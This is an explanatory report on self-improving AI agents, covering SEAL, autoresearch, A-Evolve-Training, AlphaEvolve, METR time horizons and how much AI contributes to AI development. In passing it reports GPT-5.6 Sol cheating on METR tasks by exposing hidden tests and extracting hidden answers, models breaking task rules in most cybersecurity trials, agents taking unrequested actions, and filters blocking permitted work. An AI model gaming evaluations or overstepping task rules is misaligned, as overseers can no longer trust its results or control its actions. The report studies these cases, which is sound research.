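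For the DeepSeek runs, whether a search pays for itself depends mainly on whether its gain transfers to new work. On work like the SWE-bench Pro sample, where all three methods gained more than 25 points, each search would pay for itself within four tasks. On work like the Verified sample, ELITE would take two tasks to pay for itself and HGM would take 47, though HGM's 1.3-point gain there may be due to chance. The DGM would never recover its $45 on such work, because its average score on Verified fell slightly.

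These figures depend heavily on the value of a fix. If a fix were worth $1 instead of $50, ELITE would need 86 tasks on work like Verified. The figures also leave out the time engineers spend setting up the search and reviewing the edits, which could easily cost more than $8.

The same approach works for comparing a search with repeated attempts. In the DeepSeek runs, one attempt at a task cost at most about 6 cents, judging by the DGM's total bill. Four extra attempts per task would therefore cost as much as an ELITE run after about 36 tasks, and as much as an original DGM run after about 940. Beyond those points, rewriting is cheaper if it brings the same gain without making the agent more expensive to run. The Terminal-Bench results are a reason to check that on fresh tasks first.

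A single call is the better choice when everything the model needs fits in the prompt and a person can easily check the answer, as with translating a letter or explaining an error message. A fixed scaffold suits small numbers of tasks, work where nobody can reliably test an edit, and settings where the procedure has to stay the same from day to day. It is also a sensible starting point when a simple scaffold already solves most tasks, because trying a newer model or a second attempt takes little effort. Rewriting helps more when the agent will do many similar tasks with poor tools, or has to work for hours in an unfamiliar environment that gives plenty of feedback. For repeated work, engineers can run the search in advance, test the result on new tasks and freeze it before using it.

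## Systems that also change the model's weights

An agent that rewrites only its scaffold can get more out of its model, but the model still limits the result. Let S(θ, Σ) be the score of an agent with weights θ and scaffold Σ. With the weights fixed, the best score that any search could reach is

S*(θ) = max S(θ, Σ), with Σ ranging over all possible scaffolds.

Editing the scaffold can bring the agent closer to S*(θ), while changing the weights can raise or lower S*(θ) itself. This limit may be far above what the model achieves in a single call, because a scaffold can run programs the model has written. Gödel Agent solved the puzzle of making 24 this way. But the model has to be good enough to write such programs, and GPT-5-Nano did worse in Live-SWE-agent when it could make its own tools.

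New weights affect every call to the model. An ability stored in the weights takes up no room in the prompt and doesn't have to be retrieved from saved notes. If the same model also proposes the changes to the agent, better weights could lead to better proposals. The drawbacks are that engineers can't read a change to billions of numbers as they can a rewritten tool, and that training a model on one subject can make it worse at others.

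A system can change a model's weights by writing new material for a fixed training program, or by rewriting the training program.

### A model that writes its own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe a system called SEAL, in which a model writes text and then trains on it. They compare this to a student who rewrites a lecture as notes before an exam. In their main experiment, a model had to learn encyclopedia passages from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, well enough to answer questions about them without seeing the text.

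SEAL consists of two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop updates the weights:

1. The model reads a passage and lists its implications. For a passage about a bridge, it might write that the bridge replaced a ferry and that it opened before the railway came. Zweiger and colleagues call this text a self-edit.
2. A training program fine-tunes the model on the passage and the self-edit, meaning that it trains the model a little further on this small amount of text. In their notation, θ′ = SFT(θ, SE).
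3. The updated model answers questions about the passage from memory.

To save computing, the training program keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. If W is a table of weights, the model uses W + BA, where B and A are much smaller tables. For example, if W is 4,000 by 4,000, B can be 4,000 by 32 and A 32 by 4,000, so the program adjusts 256,000 numbers rather than 16 million.

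The outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. Because training involves randomness, the system tries each self-edit three times on a copy of the model, then keeps the one with the best average score for each passage. It then trains the model on the 50 winners so that it will write more like them. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning. Zweiger and colleagues tried more elaborate forms but found them unstable. Even the simple form takes 750 small training runs per round, or about six hours on two Nvidia H100 processors.

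The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, on 974 questions about 200 new passages. The model learned a single passage at a time in one test and all 200 in one training run in the other.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and self-edits, no outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
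| Passage and notes from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL, after two rounds of the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the bare passage made almost no difference. With one passage at a time, writing notes added 6.2 points, and learning to write better ones added another 7.3. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1's notes in that test is about seven questions, so the two did about equally well. That is still a good result for such a small model. With 200 passages, its lead is more convincing, at about 43 questions.

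A static model could have done this task more simply. Zweiger and colleagues chose SQuAD partly because the model can understand the passages when they are in the prompt. For a few hundred passages, a program that finds the right one and pastes it into the prompt would probably work well. Changing the weights makes more sense when the material is too large for the prompt or the model has to combine many parts of it.

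In a second experiment, the self-edits contained settings rather than text. The tasks came from ARC, a set of puzzles that involve working out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. For each puzzle, a model with about one billion weights chose how to make more examples, for instance by rotating or flipping the originals, and how fast and how long to train on the results. On eight new puzzles, 29 of its 40 self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of 40 before the outer loop and none without any training. But the researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and it solved all of them with settings chosen by people. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to configure its own training, but not how well it would do on ARC as a whole.

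SEAL closes the loop in a limited sense. The model produced by one round of the outer loop writes the self-edits in the next. The copies that learned the passages are not used again, so the model gets better at writing self-edits without retaining knowledge from the passages. Like STOP, SEAL scores its improver directly by the results it produces. Returns diminished after the second round, perhaps because the model had by then settled on breaking passages into short facts.

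The evidence that the model got better at writing self-edits is good but confounded, because the same model also learns from them. Part of the gain could come from its having become a better learner. To test this, researchers could give self-edits from the early and late versions to the same learner.

People also limited what SEAL could change. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the scaffold. In both SEAL and the follow-up, however, a self-edit can only supply data and settings to a fixed update procedure.

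Two small Qwen models went through more rounds of training, ten in total, in *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026). On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, both models ended well above where they started, with some setbacks along the way. On ScienceWorld, a text game about simple experiments, scores stayed near the baseline before rising in later rounds. On SearchQA, which tests question answering, scores hardly changed. The paper concludes that repeated training helps only if the task still offers useful behavior for the model to learn.

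### Why new training can erase old knowledge

A model stores everything it knows in the same weights, so a lesson about one subject can disturb another. The update rule from the first section shows how. Let L_new be the error on new material and L_old the error on something the model already knows. After a small training step on the new material,

L_old(after) ≈ L_old(before) − η ∇L_old · ∇L_new.

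The product ∇L_old · ∇L_new compares, weight by weight, the changes that would reduce error on the old and new material. If it is positive, training on the new material also reduces the old error. If it is negative, the changes conflict and the old error grows. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

Zweiger and colleagues measured this in SEAL by giving the model a series of passages, updating its weights after each one, and retesting it on all the earlier passages. Its scores on those passages gradually declined but did not collapse. The researchers had not tried to prevent the decline. They suggest penalizing self-edits that harm earlier knowledge, or restricting updates to directions that don't affect it.

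Their test covers only what the model had recently learned. A self-improving agent would also need to check whether an update had harmed its ability to program, follow instructions or write the next self-edit. Scaffold memory is safer in this respect because adding a note doesn't change existing ones, although the search program may stop finding them.

Forgetting may also explain why SEAL did worse with 200 passages than with one. Zweiger and colleagues suspect that the updates interfered with each other. But the model without the outer loop did slightly better with 200 passages, so interference can't be the whole explanation.

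### Karpathy's 700 experiments

A model's training program is code, so a coding agent can try to improve it. Fortune (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, left an agent running for two days to improve the training of a small language model. He called the system autoresearch.

*How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* describes an agent that could edit only one file, which contained the training code. It could not change the data preparation or the evaluation. Every experiment trained a model for five minutes, so the agent could run about twelve an hour. If a change improved the score, the system kept it and the next experiment built on it. Otherwise, the system undid it. The agent could read the record of earlier experiments when deciding what to try next.

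The score was the number of bits per byte,

bpb = −(1/B) Σ log₂ p(token | text so far),

where the sum runs over a sample of text that the model did not train on and B is the sample's length in bytes. This is the training error from the first section in different units. A lower number means that the model predicts the text better.

In about 700 experiments, the agent found 20 changes that helped. According to the newsletter *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model and cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

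The result on the larger model matters more than the count of 20. With 700 attempts and one short run for each, some changes will look good by luck, but lucky changes wouldn't make a different model train faster. Karpathy had also tuned the code by hand beforehand. Even so, *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* cautions that this was a small early trial and not a controlled study. The trial didn't compare the agent with an ordinary automated search over the same settings, so it is hard to tell how much the agent's judgment contributed.

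The agent improved the training code, but the model behind the agent stayed the same throughout. The model trained with that code never ran an experiment, and a model of GPT-2's quality could not have done so.

### Four rounds on a 30-billion-parameter model

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to a much larger model, Nvidia's Nemotron, which has 30 billion parameters (weights). Nemotron had to solve logic puzzles in a public competition, and the agents changed its post-training, which builds particular skills into a model that can already predict text.

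The campaign consisted of four rounds of eight agents. In each round, one agent reran the standard setup to show how much scores vary by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change. They could edit the training data, the mixture of puzzle types and the training settings, and they launched the training jobs and fixed failures themselves. Another agent summarized the results. A meta agent then rewrote the search policy, a document listing what the next eight agents should try and avoid.

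The system had two scores to go by. One came from the team's own test puzzles and the other from the competition's leaderboard.

| Round | Main approach | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Setup prepared by people | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combining earlier improvements | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Fitting the weakest type of puzzle | 0.93 | 0.85 |
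| 4 | Rebalancing the types of puzzle | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry had 0.87, and the system's entry ranked eighth out of roughly 4,000 on 1 June 2026.

In the third round, the agents raised the score on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. This pushed the internal score to a record, but the leaderboard score barely changed. When another agent gave equation puzzles less weight, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. So the meta agent asked for changes that would improve the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one.

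Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. That claim is somewhat too strong. The system did find out for itself that equation puzzles were misleading it, but people had already given the meta agent fixed instructions to rank the leaderboard above the internal score and to watch the gap between them.

Shi and colleagues call the leaderboard score held out, but the system used it after each round to plan the next one, so by the end the leaderboard was no longer a fresh test. Since the campaign ran only once, the last two gains of one point could also be luck. The full rise from 0.80 to 0.86 is harder to attribute to chance.

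People built and checked the initial setup, but no one intervened after that until the final entry. They had also abandoned an earlier design in which specialized agents for data, training and evaluation passed work to one another. Shi and colleagues found that the earlier design mixed unnoticed variation with the intended changes, so they started every trial from the same model and code, and no round built on the winner of an earlier one. Karpathy's agent could build on each success because a doubtful result took five minutes to check, whereas checking one at 30 billion parameters takes another full training run.

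The improved model did not run the next round here either. The researchers don't name the model behind their agents, but the Nemotron model was the subject of the experiments and had no part in designing them. The search policy did carry over, so the search changed from round to round, but it's unclear whether it got better. The leaderboard gains were two, two, one and one points, which could mean that the policy wasn't improving or that the easy gains had already been made.

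Shi and colleagues also ran the system on Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. It completed the process both times, but they make no claim about the quality of the results because there were no human entries at those sizes for comparison.

### AlphaEvolve and the code that trains Gemini

AlphaEvolve improves other programs rather than itself, which is why the first section distinguished it from self-evolving agents. But one of those programs helps train Google's Gemini models, which AlphaEvolve runs on. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a fast Gemini model proposes many changes to a program, and a stronger one suggests more considered changes. Automatic tests score the results, and the system uses programs from a database of scored programs as starting points for later prompts.

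AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. This made one kernel, a small routine that runs constantly during training, 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The two figures fit together if the kernel takes up only a small share of training. If a part that takes a share f of the total time becomes s times as fast, then

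new time / old time = 1 − f + f/s.

With s = 1.23 and a ratio of 0.99, f is about 5 per cent, so even a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only about 5 per cent.

One per cent of Gemini's training is still a lot of computing. Google DeepMind also says that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimize a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, which may matter more in the long run. Gains may also be larger in code that experts have tuned less heavily. In an update, Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the chemistry software company Schrödinger used AlphaEvolve to train and run its models of atomic forces roughly four times as fast.

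The loop can close if engineers use the faster code to train a Gemini model that later powers AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve has improved the training of its own underlying models, but reports no test of whether a model trained this way finds better algorithms than its predecessor. A faster kernel shortens training but doesn't improve the model unless engineers use the savings for more training. If each round cut training time by another 1 per cent, it would take 69 rounds to halve it.

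### Control of training, hardware and testing

One could object that having an improved model run the next round counts as real recursion only if the AI system also controls its training, hardware and real-world testing.

None of these systems comes close to that. A-Evolve-Training's agents had a good deal of control over training, but not over the starting model or the processors. Its third round had the best internal score of the four, so without a score from outside, the system would have kept going in the wrong direction. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, but people still design and manufacture the chips.

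Partial loops could still speed up progress, even if all this is true. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) notes that people remain involved but that design cycles are getting shorter. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* says that code written by AI already goes into the systems that train and evaluate later models. Whether an AI system controls training, hardware and testing is mostly a question of how autonomous it is. As the first section explained, a process can be recursive even with people at every stage.

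The work that a partial loop leaves out limits how much it can achieve, as in the formula for AlphaEvolve's kernel. Suppose a new model takes 12 months to develop, and AI makes half of that work four times as fast. The next model then takes 7.5 months, with people still in charge of hardware and testing. If the other half stays as slow as before, the total can't fall below six months, however much faster the first half becomes. Training runs, chip production and trials with real users are likely to be in the slower half, because writing code faster does little to shorten them.

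## How long agents work without human help

How much supervision a self-improving agent needs depends on how large a task it can finish alone. The best-known measure of this comes from METR, a research organization in Berkeley, California. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and uses those times as the tasks' lengths. It then estimates an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the agent has an 80% chance.

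A time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks that a model completes half the time, not how long an agent runs. BabyAGI could run all night without producing a weather report, and a modern agent may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time. In late 2025, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours on an app resembling Slack, the workplace chat program. METR's highest time horizon estimate for any model that year was under five hours. The two figures don't conflict, because Anthropic's is the length of a run. In some 2026 tests, agents carried out long series of unrequested actions, which shows persistence rather than self-rewriting.

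### From timed tasks to a curve

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the length of a task is measured. For most tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow person raises it less than they would raise an ordinary average. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

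METR then puts a language model in a scaffold, tries it on a small separate set of tasks and makes any adjustments by hand. The agent attempts each task in the main set six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this as a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time, which amounts to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

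where t is the length of the task. When t = h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives

80% horizon = h × 4^(−1/β).

With h at two hours and β at 1, the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes.

These estimates describe a model together with a scaffold that people chose. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that much of the recent progress probably comes from scaffolds and tools such as code interpreters rather than larger models. METR's series can't separate the effects of models and scaffolds, because both changed over the years. METR's procedure doesn't include self-rewriting, so the series is not evidence for it.

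### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

GPT-4, the model behind early AutoGPT, has a 50% horizon of about three and a half minutes. The table shows how much longer the horizons of later models are.

| Model | Date of estimate | 50% horizon (95% interval where available) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, released March 2023 | January 2026 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min (1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min) |
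| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 4 h 49 min (upper limit over 20 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | about 12 h (5 to 66 h) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | at least 16 h |

Task length doubled just over eight times between the first row and the last, a span of a little more than three years, or once in less than five months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, but noted that the pace might have increased since 2024.

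Small differences between rows mean little, partly because the set of tasks changed. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated 14 models. In March it corrected a statistical mistake. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gave GPT-5's horizon as three hours, although the model had not changed.

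### Why estimates above 16 hours are unreliable

To find the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent can do and tasks that are too hard for it. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so, as Lee explains, METR could tell that the model was better than earlier ones but not by how much. Claude Mythos Preview was better still, and METR added it to the chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

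The formula shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and β is 0.6, close to its value for Claude Opus 4.5. An agent that solves 60% of those tasks has an estimated 50% horizon of 31 hours. The estimate rises to 66 hours at 70% and 161 hours at 80%. With only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, the standard error of a success rate on them is about eight percentage points, so luck alone could double the estimate.

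GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, added a different problem. When METR (2026) tested it in June, it cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. On one task, it put code into its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats such runs:

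| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leave them out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count them as successes | over 270 h | far outside the reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a user who wants the job done properly but may underestimate what the model could have done honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding the answers. Excluding the runs removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks.

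Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. At $150 an hour, one person's attempt at a 200-hour task would cost $30,000. On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially on the new tasks, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding.

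### How errors compound

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, and any error ruins the result. Its chance of success is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If errors at each step are independent, halving an agent's error rate from 5 to 2.5 per cent per step raises its chance of completing a 20-step task from 36 to 60 per cent. It also doubles the number of steps the agent can take before its chance of success falls to 36 per cent, so a small gain in reliability can greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete.

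The calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that can correct itself. If it notices and repairs four out of five errors, only 1 per cent of steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of success over 20 steps is 82 per cent. Early AutoGPT had no independent check that could trigger such repairs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

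If lasting errors occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−λt). The ratio between the two horizons is then the same for every agent:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32.

This prediction is easy to test against published figures. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (The Decoder) gives both horizons for Opus 4.5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, relays METR's figures for GPT-5. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

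| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h | 4 h | at most 0.25 |

All three models fall short of the prediction, and Claude Opus 4.5 misses it by a factor of more than three. Its success rate is lower than expected on short tasks and declines slowly as tasks get longer. In METR's curve, doubling the length of a task multiplies Opus 4.5's odds of failure by only about 1.5, whereas a constant failure rate would at least double them.

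The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent can fail a short task because the task requires something the model can't do at all, while a long task may consist of routine work.

Errors can compound at a steady rate within each kind of task without producing the ratio of 0.32 overall. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but its 50% horizon is 18 hours on 60 per cent of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40 per cent. Over the whole set, its chance of success falls to 80 per cent at about 28 minutes and to 50 per cent at about 4 hours 46 minutes, almost exactly the figures for Claude Opus 4.5. Other mixtures would fit equally well, and noise may explain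 part of the gap, given how uncertain the model's 50% horizon is.

Retrying helps with tasks that an agent sometimes solves, but not with those it always fails, and a user who leaves an agent unattended may not know in advance which kind a task is. Marcus objects that a 50% success rate doesn't show whether an agent is reliable. The 80% horizon partly addresses this objection, but many jobs need a much higher success rate. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If an agent's failure rate stayed constant throughout a task, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply a 99% horizon of only 14 minutes. Measured 80% horizons are shorter than this assumption predicts, so the true 99% horizon may be even shorter.

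### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, few require conserving a limited resource, and few attach severe consequences to mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, because the tasks have separated weak models from strong ones for years. But they don't establish how well an agent will do when instructions are vague or mistakes have serious consequences.

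Some very large jobs are nearly as well defined as benchmark tasks. In July 2026, agents directed by one engineer ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. A port has an unusually clear goal, because the new program should do what the old one did, and existing tests can often check this. Much of the work also divides into smaller pieces. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, and translating a program file by file is partly like that, although the files have to work together. The port shows how much agents can produce under an engineer's direction, but it doesn't show that they could have worked for 11 days without it.

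AI companies' internal records give a better idea of how agents perform at ordinary technical work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. An agent with METR's 12-hour horizon would be expected to complete more than half of these longer tasks. Success also varied widely with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

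Naam uses company data to estimate 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for unclear or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR measures a task's length by timing people who are new to the project, who by Naam's account might take up to ten times as long as a specialist. Allowing for that would leave a gap of three or four times. His benchmark figures are also extrapolated from a general index of capability rather than measured on the agents that the companies used. Even so, his estimates are a good reason not to assume that an agent with a 16-hour horizon can be left alone for two working days.

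Agents do even worse on GDPx, a benchmark of realistic professional tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. Each task has an eight-hour limit. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12 per cent. That was Claude Opus 5.5, at about $51 per task, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Only one model scored above zero in the finance tasks, where an agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files, and none did in law. Safety filters lowered some scores by blocking work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so the totals understate what those models could do without filters. Agents working alone also have to stay within limits, but in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, the models broke at least one of the task's rules.

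### Work without a clear finish

Open-ended work has no point at which a test passes and the agent can stop. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR had six models work on the contest independently, starting from a record set in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000 for computing and other operating costs.

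The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. METR estimates that each 1 per cent takes people about 16 hours of work and costs $2,500, although it calls the figure very uncertain. By that estimate, Claude Opus 4.8's gain would have taken people about 24 hours. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas could be added to the project, but many weren't very original.

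METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a low-budget version of the speedrun, where progress can be timed, and on four other tasks, including one that tests reasoning about conceptual arguments. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also had models design new evaluations of AI. Its researchers judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports.

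Training is part of the difficulty. Developers can automatically reward a model for code that passes its tests, but they cannot quickly score a choice of research direction when the results may take months to appear. A self-rewriting agent with a longer time horizon can attempt larger changes to its own program, but it still needs a way to judge them.

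## How much of AI development AI carries out

The companies that train the largest models now use them to help make the next ones. How much AI contributes depends on the step. Developing a model involves choosing research questions, designing experiments, writing code, running the training, judging the results and deciding whether to release the model.

| Step | What AI reportedly does |
|---|---|
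| Choosing questions | Suggests ideas, but at OpenAI "people still set our research priorities" |
| Designing experiments | Plans and runs some experiments alone, with ideas that are often usable but rarely original |
| Writing code | Writes over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges |
| Running training | At OpenAI, usually succeeds without help at monitoring runs, but not at launching them |
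| Judging results | Scores work that has a clear test, and does worse where there is none |
| Deciding on release | Helps with testing, but managers decide |

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both of the agents' results. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on one of the two questions. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors who have already answered a question may be reluctant to accept a different answer. Still, the outcome fits METR's finding that models are weaker at judgment than at coding.

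### What the companies count

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company accepted into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do. If engineers had only dictated to Claude the programs they would otherwise have typed, its share could have reached 80 per cent without speeding up research.

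The amount of code is more informative. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR estimated what this implies for a researcher's total output. He assumed that code was still as good and concise as before 2025, and found that coding agents alone had more than doubled that output under every standard economic model he tried. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

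A simple formula shows how much depends on the assumption about quality. Let c be the weight of coding in research:

output = code^c × other work^(1−c).

If coding has a weight of one half and other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If half of the new code is padding, useful code only quadruples and output doubles. If coding also has a weight of only one third, output is multiplied by about 1.6.

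Anthropic's other main figure is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This covers work that people still supervise. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Lenient ratings would make the share too high, but they would explain the rise only if they had also become more lenient over those months.

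If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74 per cent of the old time, a speed-up of 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. So even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't imply a doubling of speed. A larger gain would have to come from AI helping people with the work they still lead.

OpenAI describes its progress as a job title. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would keep an experienced researcher busy for a few days. But more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed still needed human intervention. The company's next goal, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, has a target date of March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic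 using AI to speed up its own development?*

Participants in a survey that METR (2026) published in May estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. The difference may partly come from people using AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the effort. METR gives tentative reasons to think that even the value estimates are too high. In a separate review that month, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. METR considered the results little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

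### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside assessment is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic started the process, according to its co-founder Sam McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR accepted no payment but that Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

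METR held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, internal surveys, and Anthropic's spending on running agents. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by thezvi, lists this material. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

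METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
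| AECI under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI with models from all developers | 1.4 |

A ratio like this is sensitive to the earlier rate. For example, if Anthropic's models now gain 16 points a year and seem to have gained 8 a year before, the acceleration is a factor of 2. If the true earlier rate was 10, the factor is 1.6. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gives two possible explanations for the lower result with all developers' models. The early figures may be understated, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

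The estimate also relies on models that the public can't test. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. thezvi concedes that, with released models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady pace. The recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders therefore can't check the part of the data that matters most, though it makes sense to include it because Anthropic does its research with its best models, not just those it sells.

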